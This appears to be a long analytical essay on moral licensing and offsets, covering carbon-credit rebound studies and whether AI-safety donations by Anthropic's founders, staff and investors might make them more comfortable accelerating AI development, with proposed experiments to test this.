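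The people behind these studies have interests and opinions too. Sylvera sells ratings of carbon credits and MSCI sells data on the carbon market, so both benefit when companies keep buying credits. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group critical of offsetting, conceived and funded the Öko-Institut review, and Stolz commented on a draft. Probst co-wrote *Carbon credits are failing to help with climate change* (Macintosh, Trencher and colleagues, 2025), which calls the idea behind offsets "fatally flawed". Because he is so critical of offsets, his opinions are unlikely to explain his and Stolz's finding that credits rarely slow companies' efforts to cut emissions.

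### Misconduct after corporate good works

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni tested whether people inside an organisation feel entitled to behave worse once it has done good, which emissions data can't show. They hired more than 3,000 people online for a short job, without telling them that they were in an experiment. Some workers learned that their employer was giving money to charity. The share who cheated the employer by shirking their main task was 20 percent higher among these workers than among the rest.

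That increase is relative, so if 20 in 100 workers would have shirked anyway, about 24 did so after hearing about the charity. A licensing effect of 0.15, the same size as in Many Labs 3, would produce that difference. List and Momeni ran further versions of the experiment to find the cause and concluded that it was probably moral licensing. Random assignment rules out the selection problems found in the studies of carbon credits.

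The workers had given nothing themselves, so if List and Momeni are right, an organisation's good deed can license the people who work for it. Staff at a company that buys offsets might then take less care, even though the money isn't theirs. But the workers may instead have resented seeing money go to charity rather than to their wages, or assumed that a generous employer wouldn't check their work closely. The experiment also differs from offsetting in important ways. The workers harmed their employer, whereas a company's emissions harm outsiders, and the charity was unrelated to the harm. The job was also temporary, so the workers had no career or reputation at the firm to protect.

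In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) used archival data on 49 Fortune 500 companies and found that those with a stronger record of corporate social responsibility later treated their stakeholders, such as employees and customers, less responsibly. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a point of displaying their morality in public. Ormiston and Wong attribute the pattern to moral credits.

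Selection is at least as serious a problem here as in the studies of carbon credits. Large and prominent companies attract more attention, so both their good works and their misconduct are more likely to be recorded. Some leaders may also do good works first because they expect trouble, like the people who took care to show they weren't racist before turning down a Black job candidate. The link with public displays of morality fits the finding that licensing is strongest in front of an audience. But an executive who cares mainly about appearances might both publicise good works and behave badly without either causing the other, and with only 49 companies it is hard to distinguish that from licensing.

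## How much rebound cancels an offset

A harmful activity can grow more before its offset backfires if the offset is more effective or grows along with the activity.

### Offsets that grow with the activity

PG&E's customers paid a surcharge on every kilowatt-hour, so a household that used more power also paid to cancel more emissions. Let H be the harm the household would have done without the offset, r the proportional rise in its use that the offset caused, and e the share of the harm that the offset really cancels. The household now does harm of H(1 + r), and a share 1 − e of that remains:

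net harm = H(1 + r)(1 − e)

The offset backfires when net harm is greater than H, which happens when

r > e / (1 − e)

If the offset actually cancels 5 percent of the harm, total harm increases once the activity rises by more than about 5.3 percent. The break-even rise is about 11 percent if the offset cancels 10 percent of the harm, and 100 percent if it cancels half.

If an offset cancels only 5 percent of the harm, the increases among German households on green tariffs (about 7.7 percent) and in the hostel's showers (5.4 to 15.5 percent) would outweigh it, but the increase among PG&E's households (1 to 3 percent) would not. At 10 percent, only the upper part of the hostel's range would outweigh the offset, and at 50 percent none of the increases would come close.

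*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) reports values of e, calculated by dividing real reductions by credits issued. It uses studies that measured projects against a control group or another credible benchmark. The projects had issued almost a billion credits, about a fifth of the world total. HFC-23 and SF₆ in the table are greenhouse gases that some factories produce as waste.

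| Type of project | Share of credits that were real (e) | Rise in the buyer's activity at which the offset backfires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind power in China, forest management in the US | None found | Any rise |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | 12% |
| Destroying SF₆ | 16% | 20% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | 33% |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | 215% |
| All projects studied | Under 16% | Under 19% |

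Credits of average quality would therefore still reduce emissions on balance after almost any rebound researchers have measured in households, though only slightly in the hostel's case. A rebound as large as the hostel's highest estimate would cancel cookstove credits entirely. The cookstove figure already reflects a separate rebound. In a randomised trial in India, 40 percent of the households that received an efficient stove kept using the old one as well, and they burned about as much wood as households without an efficient stove. The researchers suspected some were cooking larger meals.

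PG&E spent its customers' money partly on reducing logging in Californian forests and partly on capturing methane from landfills and a dairy farm. The review found no suitable studies of landfill projects, so the scheme's e, the share of claimed cuts that were real, is uncertain. But the formula gives the smallest e that avoids a backfire, r / (1 + r), which is about 3 percent for a 3 percent rebound. The scheme therefore reduced emissions unless almost none of the claimed cuts were real. Harding and Rapson found a larger long-run rise of 11.6 percent among low-income households, for which at least 10 percent of the claimed cuts would have to be real. However, they tested many subgroups, so this result may be due to chance.

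Some offsets are worthless. Harding and Rapson recount how the Vatican bought offsets that were to make it the first carbon-free state, through a company that promised to plant millions of trees in Hungary but never planted them. When an offset cancels nothing (e = 0), any rebound leaves emissions higher than they would have been without the offset.

A rebound too small to backfire still cancels part of the offset's benefit. If the offset removes a share e of the harm from each unit of an activity, and the activity then rises by a share r, the rebound cancels r(1 − e)/e of the benefit. A 3 percent rise cancels about 16 percent of the benefit when e is 16 percent, and 57 percent when e is 5 percent.

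If e is 100 percent, net harm is zero whatever r is. Improving a bad offset therefore usually reduces net harm more than preventing the rebound does. A buyer could also make up for poor quality by buying more credits. With e at 16 percent, she would need more than six credits for each tonne, and if the project cuts no emissions, no number of credits is enough.

### Fixed gifts

Most donations are lump sums. The donor gives an amount that prevents some fixed quantity of harm, b, and this doesn't change if she goes on to do more harm:

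net harm = H(1 + r) − b

The gift backfires when r is greater than b/H.

The following table compares a per-unit offset that cancels half the harm with a fixed gift that prevents 50 tonnes, for someone who would otherwise emit 100 tonnes:

| Rise in the activity | Net harm with the per-unit offset | Net harm with the fixed gift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| 10% | 55 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
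| 50% | 75 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 100% | 100 tonnes | 150 tonnes |

Each extra tonne emitted raises net emissions by a full tonne under the fixed gift and by half a tonne under the per-unit offset. The fixed gift also doesn't increase the cost of extra use, so even a large gift gives the donor no financial reason to use less.

It also doesn't protect against growth in harm unrelated to the donation. Suppose we could measure the engineer's effect on AI risk, and that her work does 100 units of harm a year while her donation prevents 20. If her company gives her more computing power and the harm doubles, the doubling isn't a rebound, because the donation didn't cause it. But the donation now cancels only a tenth of the harm, and a rebound of 10 percent, rather than 20, would be enough to wipe out its benefit. A pledge of a tenth of her salary keeps up only if her pay rises as fast as the harm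 does.

Some offsets grow with only part of the harm. The German supermarket sold an offset for a fixed amount of carbon with each delivery, so the total offset grew with the number of orders but not with the length of the drive.

The smaller an offset is relative to the harm, the less rebound it takes to cancel it. Take-up of credits would increase net emissions for a company with the median credit use and median direct emissions among those that retired carbon credits in 2023 if it raised the company's direct emissions by more than 3.3 percent, even if every credit delivered the reduction it claimed. If only 16 percent of the credits did, a rise of about half a percent would be enough. If small good deeds license as much harm as large ones, a token offset could raise harm as much as a generous one while preventing far less.

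Guilt should limit the rebound from a fixed gift. A donor who understands that her gift is fixed knows it won't cover the next tonne she emits, so she has as much reason as before to feel guilty about that tonne. If guilt per unit rises with total emissions, as Harding and Rapson assume, a donor who subtracts her gift from her total would feel somewhat less guilty about the next tonne. Any larger rebound would have to come from licensing, from lenient observers, or from a donor's mistaken belief that her gift covers whatever she does.

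### When the funded project adds to the harm

The share e can also be negative, if the offset project increases the harm. This can happen when sellers create harm so that they can be paid to remove it. Probst and colleagues describe HFC-23 and SF₆ plants in Russia whose output of waste gas jumped just when the operators could earn more credits by producing more of it. HFC-23 projects still did better than the other types in the review, because factories rarely have any other reason to destroy the gas.

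Rebound can also happen when a project makes the seller more efficient and the seller uses that efficiency to grow. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, studied this among Chinese manufacturers in the Clean Development Mechanism. This scheme, under the Kyoto climate treaty, let companies in rich countries meet part of their emission limits by paying for projects in poorer ones. Most of the manufacturers' projects recovered waste heat, switched fuels or saved energy. To get approval, a firm had to show that its project wouldn't pay for itself without credit revenue.

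Chen and colleagues matched each firm that joined with firms that had similar emissions beforehand but never applied. Over the four years after a project began, emissions at the firms that joined rose 49 percent relative to the matched firms. The firms that joined had forecast a cut of about 20 percent. Their emissions per unit of output stayed the same, so the increase came from higher production.

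#### Growth the firms already expected

Some of the 49 percent increase in approved firms' emissions would have happened without the scheme, because firms that expect to grow gain more from efficient machinery and so have more reason to apply. Firms that applied but weren't approved also increased their emissions, by 25 percent. The gap between the two figures doesn't isolate the scheme's effect either, partly because the approval process favoured growing firms. The scheme's board rejected projects that looked profitable at a firm's current size, but it couldn't see how fast the firm expected to grow. The costly projects that passed were therefore most attractive to firms that planned to grow a lot.

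Chen and colleagues built a model of these decisions and used it to attribute 35 of the 49 points to the kind of firm that joined and 14 to the projects. Their 2024 draft put the split at 40 and 9, which gives some idea of how much the result depends on the modelling.

If a project that earned credits for a 20 percent cut actually raised emissions by 14 percent, each credited tonne corresponded to about 0.7 tonnes of extra emissions, so e was roughly −0.7. To break even, a buyer would have had to cut her own emissions by about 41 percent. The buyers in this scheme instead used the credits to emit more than their limits. Mistakenly attributing the whole 49 percent to the projects would put e at about −2.5.

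In VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), Chen and colleagues estimate that each tonne traded was worth $7 to the Chinese firm and $14 to the European buyer, but caused $89 of climate damage. They estimate the total loss at about $65 billion.

The data show directly that emissions did not fall per unit of output, but the finding that the projects raised emissions relies on the model. In the 2024 draft, emissions are always proportional to sales, so a project that increases sales has to increase emissions. Chen and colleagues chose this form because it matched the flat emissions per unit of output. They also assumed, rather than estimated, that a 1 percent fall in a firm's price raises the quantity it sells by 4 percent. Under that assumption, a project that makes the whole firm 2.7 percent more efficient raises its emissions by about 9 percent. If a 1 percent fall in price raised the quantity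 sold by only 2 percent, the same project would raise emissions by less than 3 percent.

### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas subtract the good from the harm, which assumes that a unit of good always makes up for a unit of harm. This is nearly true of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but not of the soot that a power station emits along with it, which harms the people who live nearby. Timing also matters. A forest that earns credits today may burn down in ten years, after the buyer has taken her extra flights. If the harm is a risk of catastrophe, a gift that reduces the risk ten years from now does nothing about the extra risk people run next year.

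**Harms that spread to competitors.** The formulas count only the buyer's own activity. Suppose each extra unit of harm she does leads competitors to do k more units. A fixed gift then backfires when

r > b / [H(1 + k)]

If competitors match her one for one, k is 1 and the break-even rise is halved. But k can be negative if her growth takes business from competitors who do the same harm. Chen and colleagues estimated in a 2024 draft that the scheme raised aggregate emissions by only about 0.1 percent, partly because the growing firms displaced others in the same polluting industries.

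Prices can spread harm even between industries that don't compete. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets*, Globus-Harris and Karney (2026) model an economy in which the government pays for clean energy through offsets. The payments always increase the supply of clean energy, but their effect on fossil energy depends on how easily one energy source can replace the other. If industry has to use them in fixed proportions, perhaps because wind power needs gas plants as backup, fossil energy grows as fast as clean energy. Total emissions can then rise even though every clean project is real and would not have happened without the money. With plausible figures for the US, they find that offsets usually cut emissions by less than the credits claim, though sometimes by more. Voluntary payments can't occur in their model, so it offers little direct evidence about private donors.

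**Good acts that would have happened anyway.** The formulas are only right if e and b count the harm that the buyer's money prevented, and sellers' figures often include projects that needed no help. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues studied 1,350 wind farms in India. They inferred that a site with offset money hadn't needed it if developers had built a less attractive site without it. They estimate that at least 52 percent of the approved offsets went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway. That puts e at 48 percent or less, which lowers the break-even rise from unlimited to at most 92 percent.

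The same problem arises on the donor's side. If the engineer would have given the same sum to safety research while working as a schoolteacher, calling it an offset for her AI job prevents no additional harm. In the formula, b is then zero, and any extra harm she feels free to do is a net loss. Any part of her gift that another funder would have provided also adds nothing to b.

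## How safety donations could make investors, staff and AI companies more comfortable accelerating

Many others are in the engineer's position. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders say they will give away shares worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many of its staff also plan to give, and some of the money will go to AI safety. If giving makes these donors more willing to accelerate AI development, that could cancel some or all of the safety benefit.

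Nobody seems to have tested this directly on AI staff, investors or companies. The worry is based on analogy with the studies of other people and firms, and on the reasons donors give.

| | Good act | Decision it might ease | Who is watching | Closest earlier evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | Giving away part of their gains | Buying or keeping a larger stake | Founders, other investors, the charities they fund | People who expect to do a good deed later allow themselves more now |
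| Staff | Pledging salary or shares | Joining, staying, or moving to capabilities work (making models more capable) | Colleagues, and friends outside the company | Licensing is strongest in front of observers, but costly deeds may bind people instead |
| Companies | Safety budgets, charitable funds, founders' pledges | Training or releasing a model sooner | Regulators, customers, shareholders, staff | Cheap carbon credits helped companies win back investors after a bad rating |

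### Investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, believes AI is a threat and has invested in companies that build it, including DeepMind and Anthropic. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he had invested to "displace money that doesn't care" and had hoped to steer the companies towards safety. By then he thought the plan had failed.

Tallinn has also defended a second policy, roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving matters more if AI advances quickly. AI shares are a hedge against fast progress, because they are worth most in the futures where he would most want money for safety.

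This differs somewhat from licensing. A licensed investor would buy more AI shares than his conscience would otherwise allow, whereas Tallinn treats the giving as one of the reasons to own them. If an investor would own no AI shares without the plan to donate, the plan causes all the acceleration his stake produces, and his donations have to offset all of it. If Tallinn is right that other investors would have supplied the money, there is little to offset. Critics reply that a company's earliest investors are much harder to replace than its later ones.

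Investors usually donate after they profit, so any moral licence has to come from expecting to donate. In the cookie-and-yogurt experiment, expecting to choose again later was enough to produce a licensing effect. But expected donations can fall through. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed several efforts to reduce the risks of AI, and FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers, according to Fortune (2025). Any acceleration of AI from the investment had already happened. Tallinn faces a milder version of this problem. He can't easily sell shares in private companies, and he concedes that his policy works poorly if AI advances very fast, which is when he thinks safety work most needs the money.

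Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk, and he feared that investing would bias his thoughts and speech in the company's favour. Promising the gains to charity would only partly solve that last problem, because a keen donor would no longer hope to get rich but would still want the shares to rise.

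Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, made his fortune at Facebook. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the funder that grew out of his foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, supported AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He therefore can't have started that giving to make up for his investment in Anthropic. By one online estimate, Coefficient Giving will provide about $1.2 billion of the $1.6 billion that donors give to AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

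The safety funding could still have licensed the investment through moral credentials. Someone with a long record of funding safety may easily conclude that his stake in an AI company must be responsible, especially since people dispute whether investing in Anthropic was harmful. But a decade of safety funding looks more like a commitment than a token, which counts against licensing.

### Staff

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share-donation programme (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The company matches longer-serving employees' pledged shares three for one and newer employees' one for one. By one estimate, employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, though many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

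If the theory about sacrifice is right, giving up this much should commit a donor more than it licenses her. But it may not feel like much of a sacrifice, because she has never spent the money and up to four shares go to charity for each one she gives. Her colleagues probably won't become more lenient towards her when half of them have done the same, but friends who work elsewhere might.

If she cares about the charities she supports, the programme also gives her a reason to want Anthropic to grow, apart from her own wealth, and a reason not to push for a delay that would lower the share price. Suppose she pledges 10,000 shares and gets the three-for-one match, so that charities will receive 40,000. Every $10 rise in the share price then adds $400,000 to the donation. She also has a reason to hold on to her shares if she thinks they will rise. Transformer reported that many staff seemed to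 think the company was undervalued, and that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. People who only wanted to get rich would behave the same way, so this doesn't show that the giving had any effect.

In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes applying for several jobs, including one at a leading AI company. He was unsure whether joining its safety team would reduce extinction risk, and he worried that the money would distort his judgement. He therefore promised himself and several people close to him that if he joined such a team, he would donate everything he earned beyond what a less lucrative job would pay. He almost immediately became much less interested in the job, although he didn't yet have an offer. He hadn't noticed that the salary was affecting him until he compared the two situations side by side. He now thinks that anyone joining such a company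 to reduce extinction risk should make the same promise.

Bailey's account describes only one person's feelings about one job. A commenter suggested that the thought of giving away large sums might have put him off, since losing money can hurt more than never getting it. Another pointed out that a promise to donate could have the opposite effect. If the two jobs were otherwise about equally useful, and the extra pay would fund good projects that nobody else would support, the donations should tip the choice towards the AI company. The promise removes a selfish reason to take the job and adds an unselfish one. For Bailey the selfish reason had evidently been stronger, and he admits that the good the money might do doesn't move him emotionally the way a large salary does.

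An Anthropic employee disagreed in an online discussion. This person had made a legally binding pledge to donate half their equity, the most the company would match, and expected to donate most of the rest. They thought that holding the shares didn't affect their decisions much, and that the good the money could do outweighed whatever bias remained. They had considered irrevocably giving up all the equity, mainly so that outsiders could point to one employee who was visibly free of this bias. The employee's account would probably not reassure Bailey, who had also believed that he didn't care much about money.

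Some staff see the job itself as their good deed. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to a role helping to design Claude's character. Someone who joins an AI company to make its models safer may feel comfortable there without donating, and donating as well would change little.

### The proposal that staff offset their work

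In 2026, participants in an online discussion considered a pledge for safety staff to refuse capabilities work and not be swayed by the prospect of promotion. One participant suggested another pledge, under which employees of AI companies would donate to AI safety to offset some or all of the harm from advancing capabilities. The participant warned against moral licensing, noted that it is hard to know how much safety a donation buys, and asked what share of pay employees would have to donate for the effects to cancel out.

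The proposer leaned towards 10 percent. They roughly estimated that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and that everyone donating a tenth of their pay would bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. This assumes that pay makes up all the spending on capabilities, but AI companies also spend enormous sums on computing. If pay were a fifth of the total, the ratio would fall to about 50 to 1. Whether either ratio would cancel the harm depends on how much good a dollar of safety spending does.

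Another participant guessed that employees would have to donate about 100 percent of their salary on average to offset the harm of their work, with wide variation between jobs. They thought that a unit of safety work does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but that safety work is hard to buy with money, which cancels most of that advantage. These guesses are consistent only if a dollar of donations buys about a twentieth as much safety work as a dollar of salary buys capabilities work. Hardly anyone could give away their entire salary, although an employee with valuable shares and a generous donation match might give as much as she is paid.

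Critics of the proposal had several objections.

An employee who donates to organisations she believes in has a reason to keep earning, and therefore to do whatever the company asks. One critic thought that a staff pledge might help employees resist pressure from inside the company, show outsiders that they can be trusted, or stop them gradually accepting bad practices, but that an offset does none of these. The critic instead suggested giving nearly everything earned above about $100,000 to a random, ineffective charity.

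The donor wastes the money on purpose, so that she gets neither the money nor the satisfaction of spending it well and has little financial reason to stay in a job she has doubts about. In the terms used for fixed gifts, b is zero, and the scheme works only if it leads her to do less harm. An engineer on $500,000 would waste $400,000 a year to get that effect. Bailey's experience suggests that some people could get much of it without the waste, because promising to donate to good causes was enough to make his salary less tempting.

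One critic objected that someone who works on safety at an AI company and then donates to AI safety work is doubling down on her own approach. If that approach turns out to be useless, or to speed up AI, her job and her donation fail together. An offset should do well in the cases where the job does harm, and the critic thought donors could look for recipients that meet this test. She might, for instance, fund groups that campaign to slow AI down. Another critic noted that a promise to support "safety causes" is so loose that the money could even go to work that accelerates capabilities.

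Some critics held that no donation can make up for helping to build something that might end the world, or that some harms can't be expressed in dollars. Another regarded economic reasoning as a way to avoid moral obligations, and asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder. The proposer answered that very few people think capabilities work is as bad as murder, and compared it to activities governments already tax or license, such as pollution and gambling.

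If those critics are right, the offset cancels nothing, but it may still relieve guilt in people who disagree with them. An employee who thinks nothing could make up for her work will get no comfort from donating. The pledge would mostly attract people who think they can make up for their work, the same people whose guilt it could relieve.

### What it costs to offset an AI subscription

Customers contribute to acceleration as well, because their payments help AI companies to grow. One donor tried to work out in late 2025 how much a subscriber would have to give to cancel that effect, using four estimates:

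- A dollar of revenue raises a company's value by about $7, which is typical for a startup. Anthropic had recently raised money at 36 times its revenue.
- A company raises new capital worth 5 to 20 percent of its value and spends it.
- The leading AI companies would spend about $66 billion in 2026.
- Cancelling the harm from all that spending would take 10 to 100 times what people were then spending on AI safety, which the donor put at $30 million to $100 million a year.

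The donor multiplied the first two inputs to get the extra spending that a dollar of subscription causes, divided this by the AI companies' total spending, and multiplied by the total cost of cancelling the harm. The average answer was 87 cents of donations per dollar of subscription, or about $17 a month on a $20 plan. The median was only 6 cents. The average is much higher because it depends heavily on a few unlikely, very expensive scenarios. Even using the most expensive figure for every input (36 times revenue, 20 percent, and $10 billion to cancel the harm) gives only $1.09.

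The donor admitted having no idea what it would cost to cancel the harm. The model assumes that money alone could make AI safe, which the donor called clearly false, and that a new donation does as much good as the average one. Some people think paying Anthropic is good on balance because it is more careful than its rivals, so there is nothing to offset. The donor doubted this.

Later figures make the fourth estimate look worse. If donors give $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, that is 16 to 53 times the spending the donor started from, which is already within the range that was supposed to be enough to cancel the harm. The two figures may not count the same organisations. But few people who worry about AI would say that donors have nearly cancelled the harm, so the range was probably too low.

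The donor decided to give $1 for every $1 spent on Claude, or $240 a year. A rebound is unlikely at that rate because the offset doubles the price of the subscription. It would make someone more likely to subscribe only if relieving her guilt were worth more than $20 a month to her. At the median rate the offset costs $1.20 a month, so much weaker guilt would be enough.

### Companies

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's founders had pledged 80 percent of their wealth. He wrote that rich people have an obligation to help, in a discussion of the concentration of wealth, which he feared could "break society". According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the company repeated the pledge in its October filing for the stock market listing, where it called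 the pledges voluntary and revocable and did not specify their timing or recipients.

So the founders present their pledge mainly as a way to reduce inequality, and money for the poor would not offset a higher risk of losing control of AI. Some of the money may still go to safety, and one online estimate is that 17 percent of the founders' stakes will pay for good safety work.

A pledge that isn't an offset can still license harmful acts. If good deeds earn general moral credit, giving away a fortune should earn a great deal of it. But moral credentials seem to explain the effect better than credit does. Greed is the obvious unflattering explanation for training a more powerful model sooner, and a founder who has promised away 80 percent of his shares can tell himself that greed isn't his reason. He would be partly right, since the promise reduces what he stands to gain. But good motives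 don't make a release safer, and he might examine the risks less carefully once he is sure his motives are good.

Even after the pledge, the founders would keep about $28 billion between them at the listing price, or $4 billion each. Together they control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98 percent of his shares and still help decide how those votes are cast, though a separate trust appoints most of the board.

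The Anthropic founders' pledge grows with the company, unlike a fixed gift. Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth in January at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. By November it was worth $112 billion, although nobody had promised a larger share. But the pledge raises the critics' objection to the staff pledge on a much larger scale, because the founders can do more good with their money if Anthropic grows faster.

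The company's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5 percent of its shares, creates this incentive. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline, reportedly the listing price of $83 a share. The fund's stake was worth about $70 billion at that price. If the share price rose 50 percent to $124.50 and the board added the extra 2 percent, the stake would be worth about $148 billion. Managers who believe in the fund would have good reason to want that rise soon. They could spend the money on AI safety, but the purposes Anthropic has mentioned include helping workers affected by AI and paying money directly to particular groups.

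Anthropic's clearest safety donation is much smaller. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. When it announced the gift, Anthropic also backed tighter controls on chip exports to preserve America's lead in AI, a policy that would hold back its foreign competitors. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing, about $10,000 for every dollar given to Public First Action. The comparison is loose because the leases run for years and Anthropic also pays for its own safety research. But even a token gift might make people more comfortable with the harm.

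A moral licence probably explains little of Anthropic's expansion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than thirteen times the figure a year earlier, and a company growing that fast would lease more computers whether or not its founders gave anything away. Its stock market listing adds pressure because shareholders expect profits, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that this will test the company's commitment to put humanity first. If the giving has any effect, it is more likely to be on close decisions, such as whether to hold back a model for three weeks after an ambiguous safety test. The staff who run such tests might also take a little less care, like the online workers who shirked more when they heard that their employer gave to charity.

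### Reasons to expect little or no effect

The donors' history counts against the idea that they give in order to feel better about AI. According to Pollard, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls a car journey with Amodei, when both were doctoral students, that they spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Neither had a fortune or an AI company then. People like this might have given away most of their money whatever they did for a living. Moral consistency would also predict that people who see themselves as acting on their values will take safety more seriously at work.

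A desire for consistency may not lead an employee who has donated to safety research to slow down, since she could be consistent by continuing to donate. She should be more willing to give again, but no experiment shows that she will be more willing to oppose a release.

Many donors would have done the same work without donating. One OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that AI catastrophe is well worth worrying about but very unlikely in the next few decades, and that they felt good about accelerating capabilities. Someone with that view has little guilt for a donation to relieve, so any gift they make to safety is a straightforward gain. The danger lies mainly with people who are uneasy enough about their work that they might leave or do less of it, but who would feel comfortable continuing if they donated. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

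Donations could also fund opposition to the companies they come from. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* discusses how donors shape effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic's thousands of employees have diverse views, that some may fund work close to the campaign for a pause in AI development, and that drug company employees often give to critics of their industry. But it predicts that Anthropic donors will mostly favour similar causes, because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company's success.

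If a good part of the money did reach critics, it would answer two of the objections to the staff pledge. The gifts would hedge against the donors' own work, and the company's growth would strengthen the people trying to restrain it, even if staff still wanted the share price to rise. Employees become free to transfer their shares in 2027, and records of the first large gifts after that should show how often the money goes to critics.

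### What a direct test would look like

The cheapest test would use employees who have already pledged to donate to safety work. Researchers could describe a realistic case in which a new model has produced a worrying but ambiguous result in a safety test, and ask how long the company should delay its release. Beforehand, a random half would answer questions about their pledge, and the other half about something neutral, such as their commute. If thinking about the pledge licenses acceleration, the first half should choose shorter delays. The researchers could also tell some people in each half that colleagues would see their answers, since licensing may depend on having an audience.

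To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, the study would need about 700 people in each half, and twice as many to detect it separately among people with and without an audience, so several companies would probably have to take part. The study would show only how a reminder affects people who chose to pledge. To test the pledge itself, a company could invite staff to join its donation programme at random times and compare those invited early with those invited later. But if the invitation persuaded only one person in five, an effect of 0.15 among those who joined would average 0.03 across everyone invited early, and the study would need more than 17,000 people in each group.

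Investors are easier to recruit than AI companies or their staff. Experimenters could give each volunteer $100 to divide between a fund of AI companies and a general fund, and let them keep what it earns. One group would hear nothing about charity. A second would learn that the experimenters will donate a fixed sum to AI safety in the volunteer's name, however the volunteer invests. A third would learn that the donation will be a share of whatever the AI fund earns. If the second group put more into AI than the first, the donation would have made people more comfortable with the investment, since investing more wouldn't increase the donation. Any further increase in the third group would measure the motive that critics of the staff pledge described, earning more in order to give more.

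Researchers can't run an experiment like this on companies, because only a handful train the most advanced models and none would let a researcher randomly decide whether it donates. The best available evidence would be internal records of release decisions from before and after a large gift, including how long each safety review took and who objected. Even with those records, it would be hard to separate the effect of Anthropic's giving from the effect of its new shareholders, because it announced its fund in October 2026 and listed on the stock market a month later.

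## How a reputation for safety can license acceleration in the eyes of others

Anthropic's shareholders, staff and regulators judge what the company does, and fear of their disapproval gives it a reason to hold back. If they judge a risky release less harshly because of the company's safety record, the release does less damage to its reputation, whether or not anyone inside the company feels freer to take risks.

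### When observers forgive

*Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) reports three studies in which participants judged someone who had done good deeds and then something dubious. In the pilot, the good deeds made participants more forgiving. The later studies varied what the good deeds were about and how clear the wrong was. Participants were more lenient toward blatant sexual harassment if the harasser had a record of fighting teenage drug use, but not if the record was of fighting sexual harassment, because that made the harasser look like a hypocrite. When the conduct was ambiguous, either record made participants more lenient, but only a record of fighting sexual harassment made the conduct itself look more innocent.

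The same pattern for an AI company would look like this:

| | The company has a good record on AI safety | The company has a good record on something else, such as poverty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The release may or may not be dangerous | Leniency: observers assume that the company has been careful | Leniency: observers excuse the company |
| The release is plainly reckless | No leniency, and a charge of hypocrisy | Some leniency |

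The Anthropic founders' pledges, which mainly concern inequality, might protect the company better than its safety research after a plainly reckless release. But Effron and Monin's participants judged individuals and had nothing at stake, whereas investors gain from a fast release and so have a motive to accept an excuse.

Admiration for one quality can also spread to unrelated ones, which psychologists call the halo effect. In 1920 Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a soldier highly on one trait tended to rate him highly on others. Someone who admires a company's safety research might likewise assume that its lobbying is honest. This could help the company more than forgiveness would, because observers who assume the best may never look for misconduct.

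People can also see hypocrisy in someone who has not pretended to be good. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* reports seven experiments and contrasts two theories of hypocrisy. One holds that hypocrites send false signals about their morality, typically by behaving better in public than in private. The paper supports the other theory, that people object to undeserved moral benefits, such as feeling more virtuous than one's behaviour merits. Someone who does harm openly and good secretly can therefore look hypocritical, because she seems to be doing the good to soothe her conscience. If the engineer's friends found out that she had been quietly donating to feel better about her job, they might think worse of her than if she had kept the money.

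### Disclosure as a licence

Admitting a problem can also earn leniency, and it may make the person who admits it behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had participants guess the value of a jar of coins they could see only from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told some guessers that their adviser wanted a high guess.

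| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high guess, and the guesser didn't know | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high guess, and the guesser knew | About $24 | About $18 |

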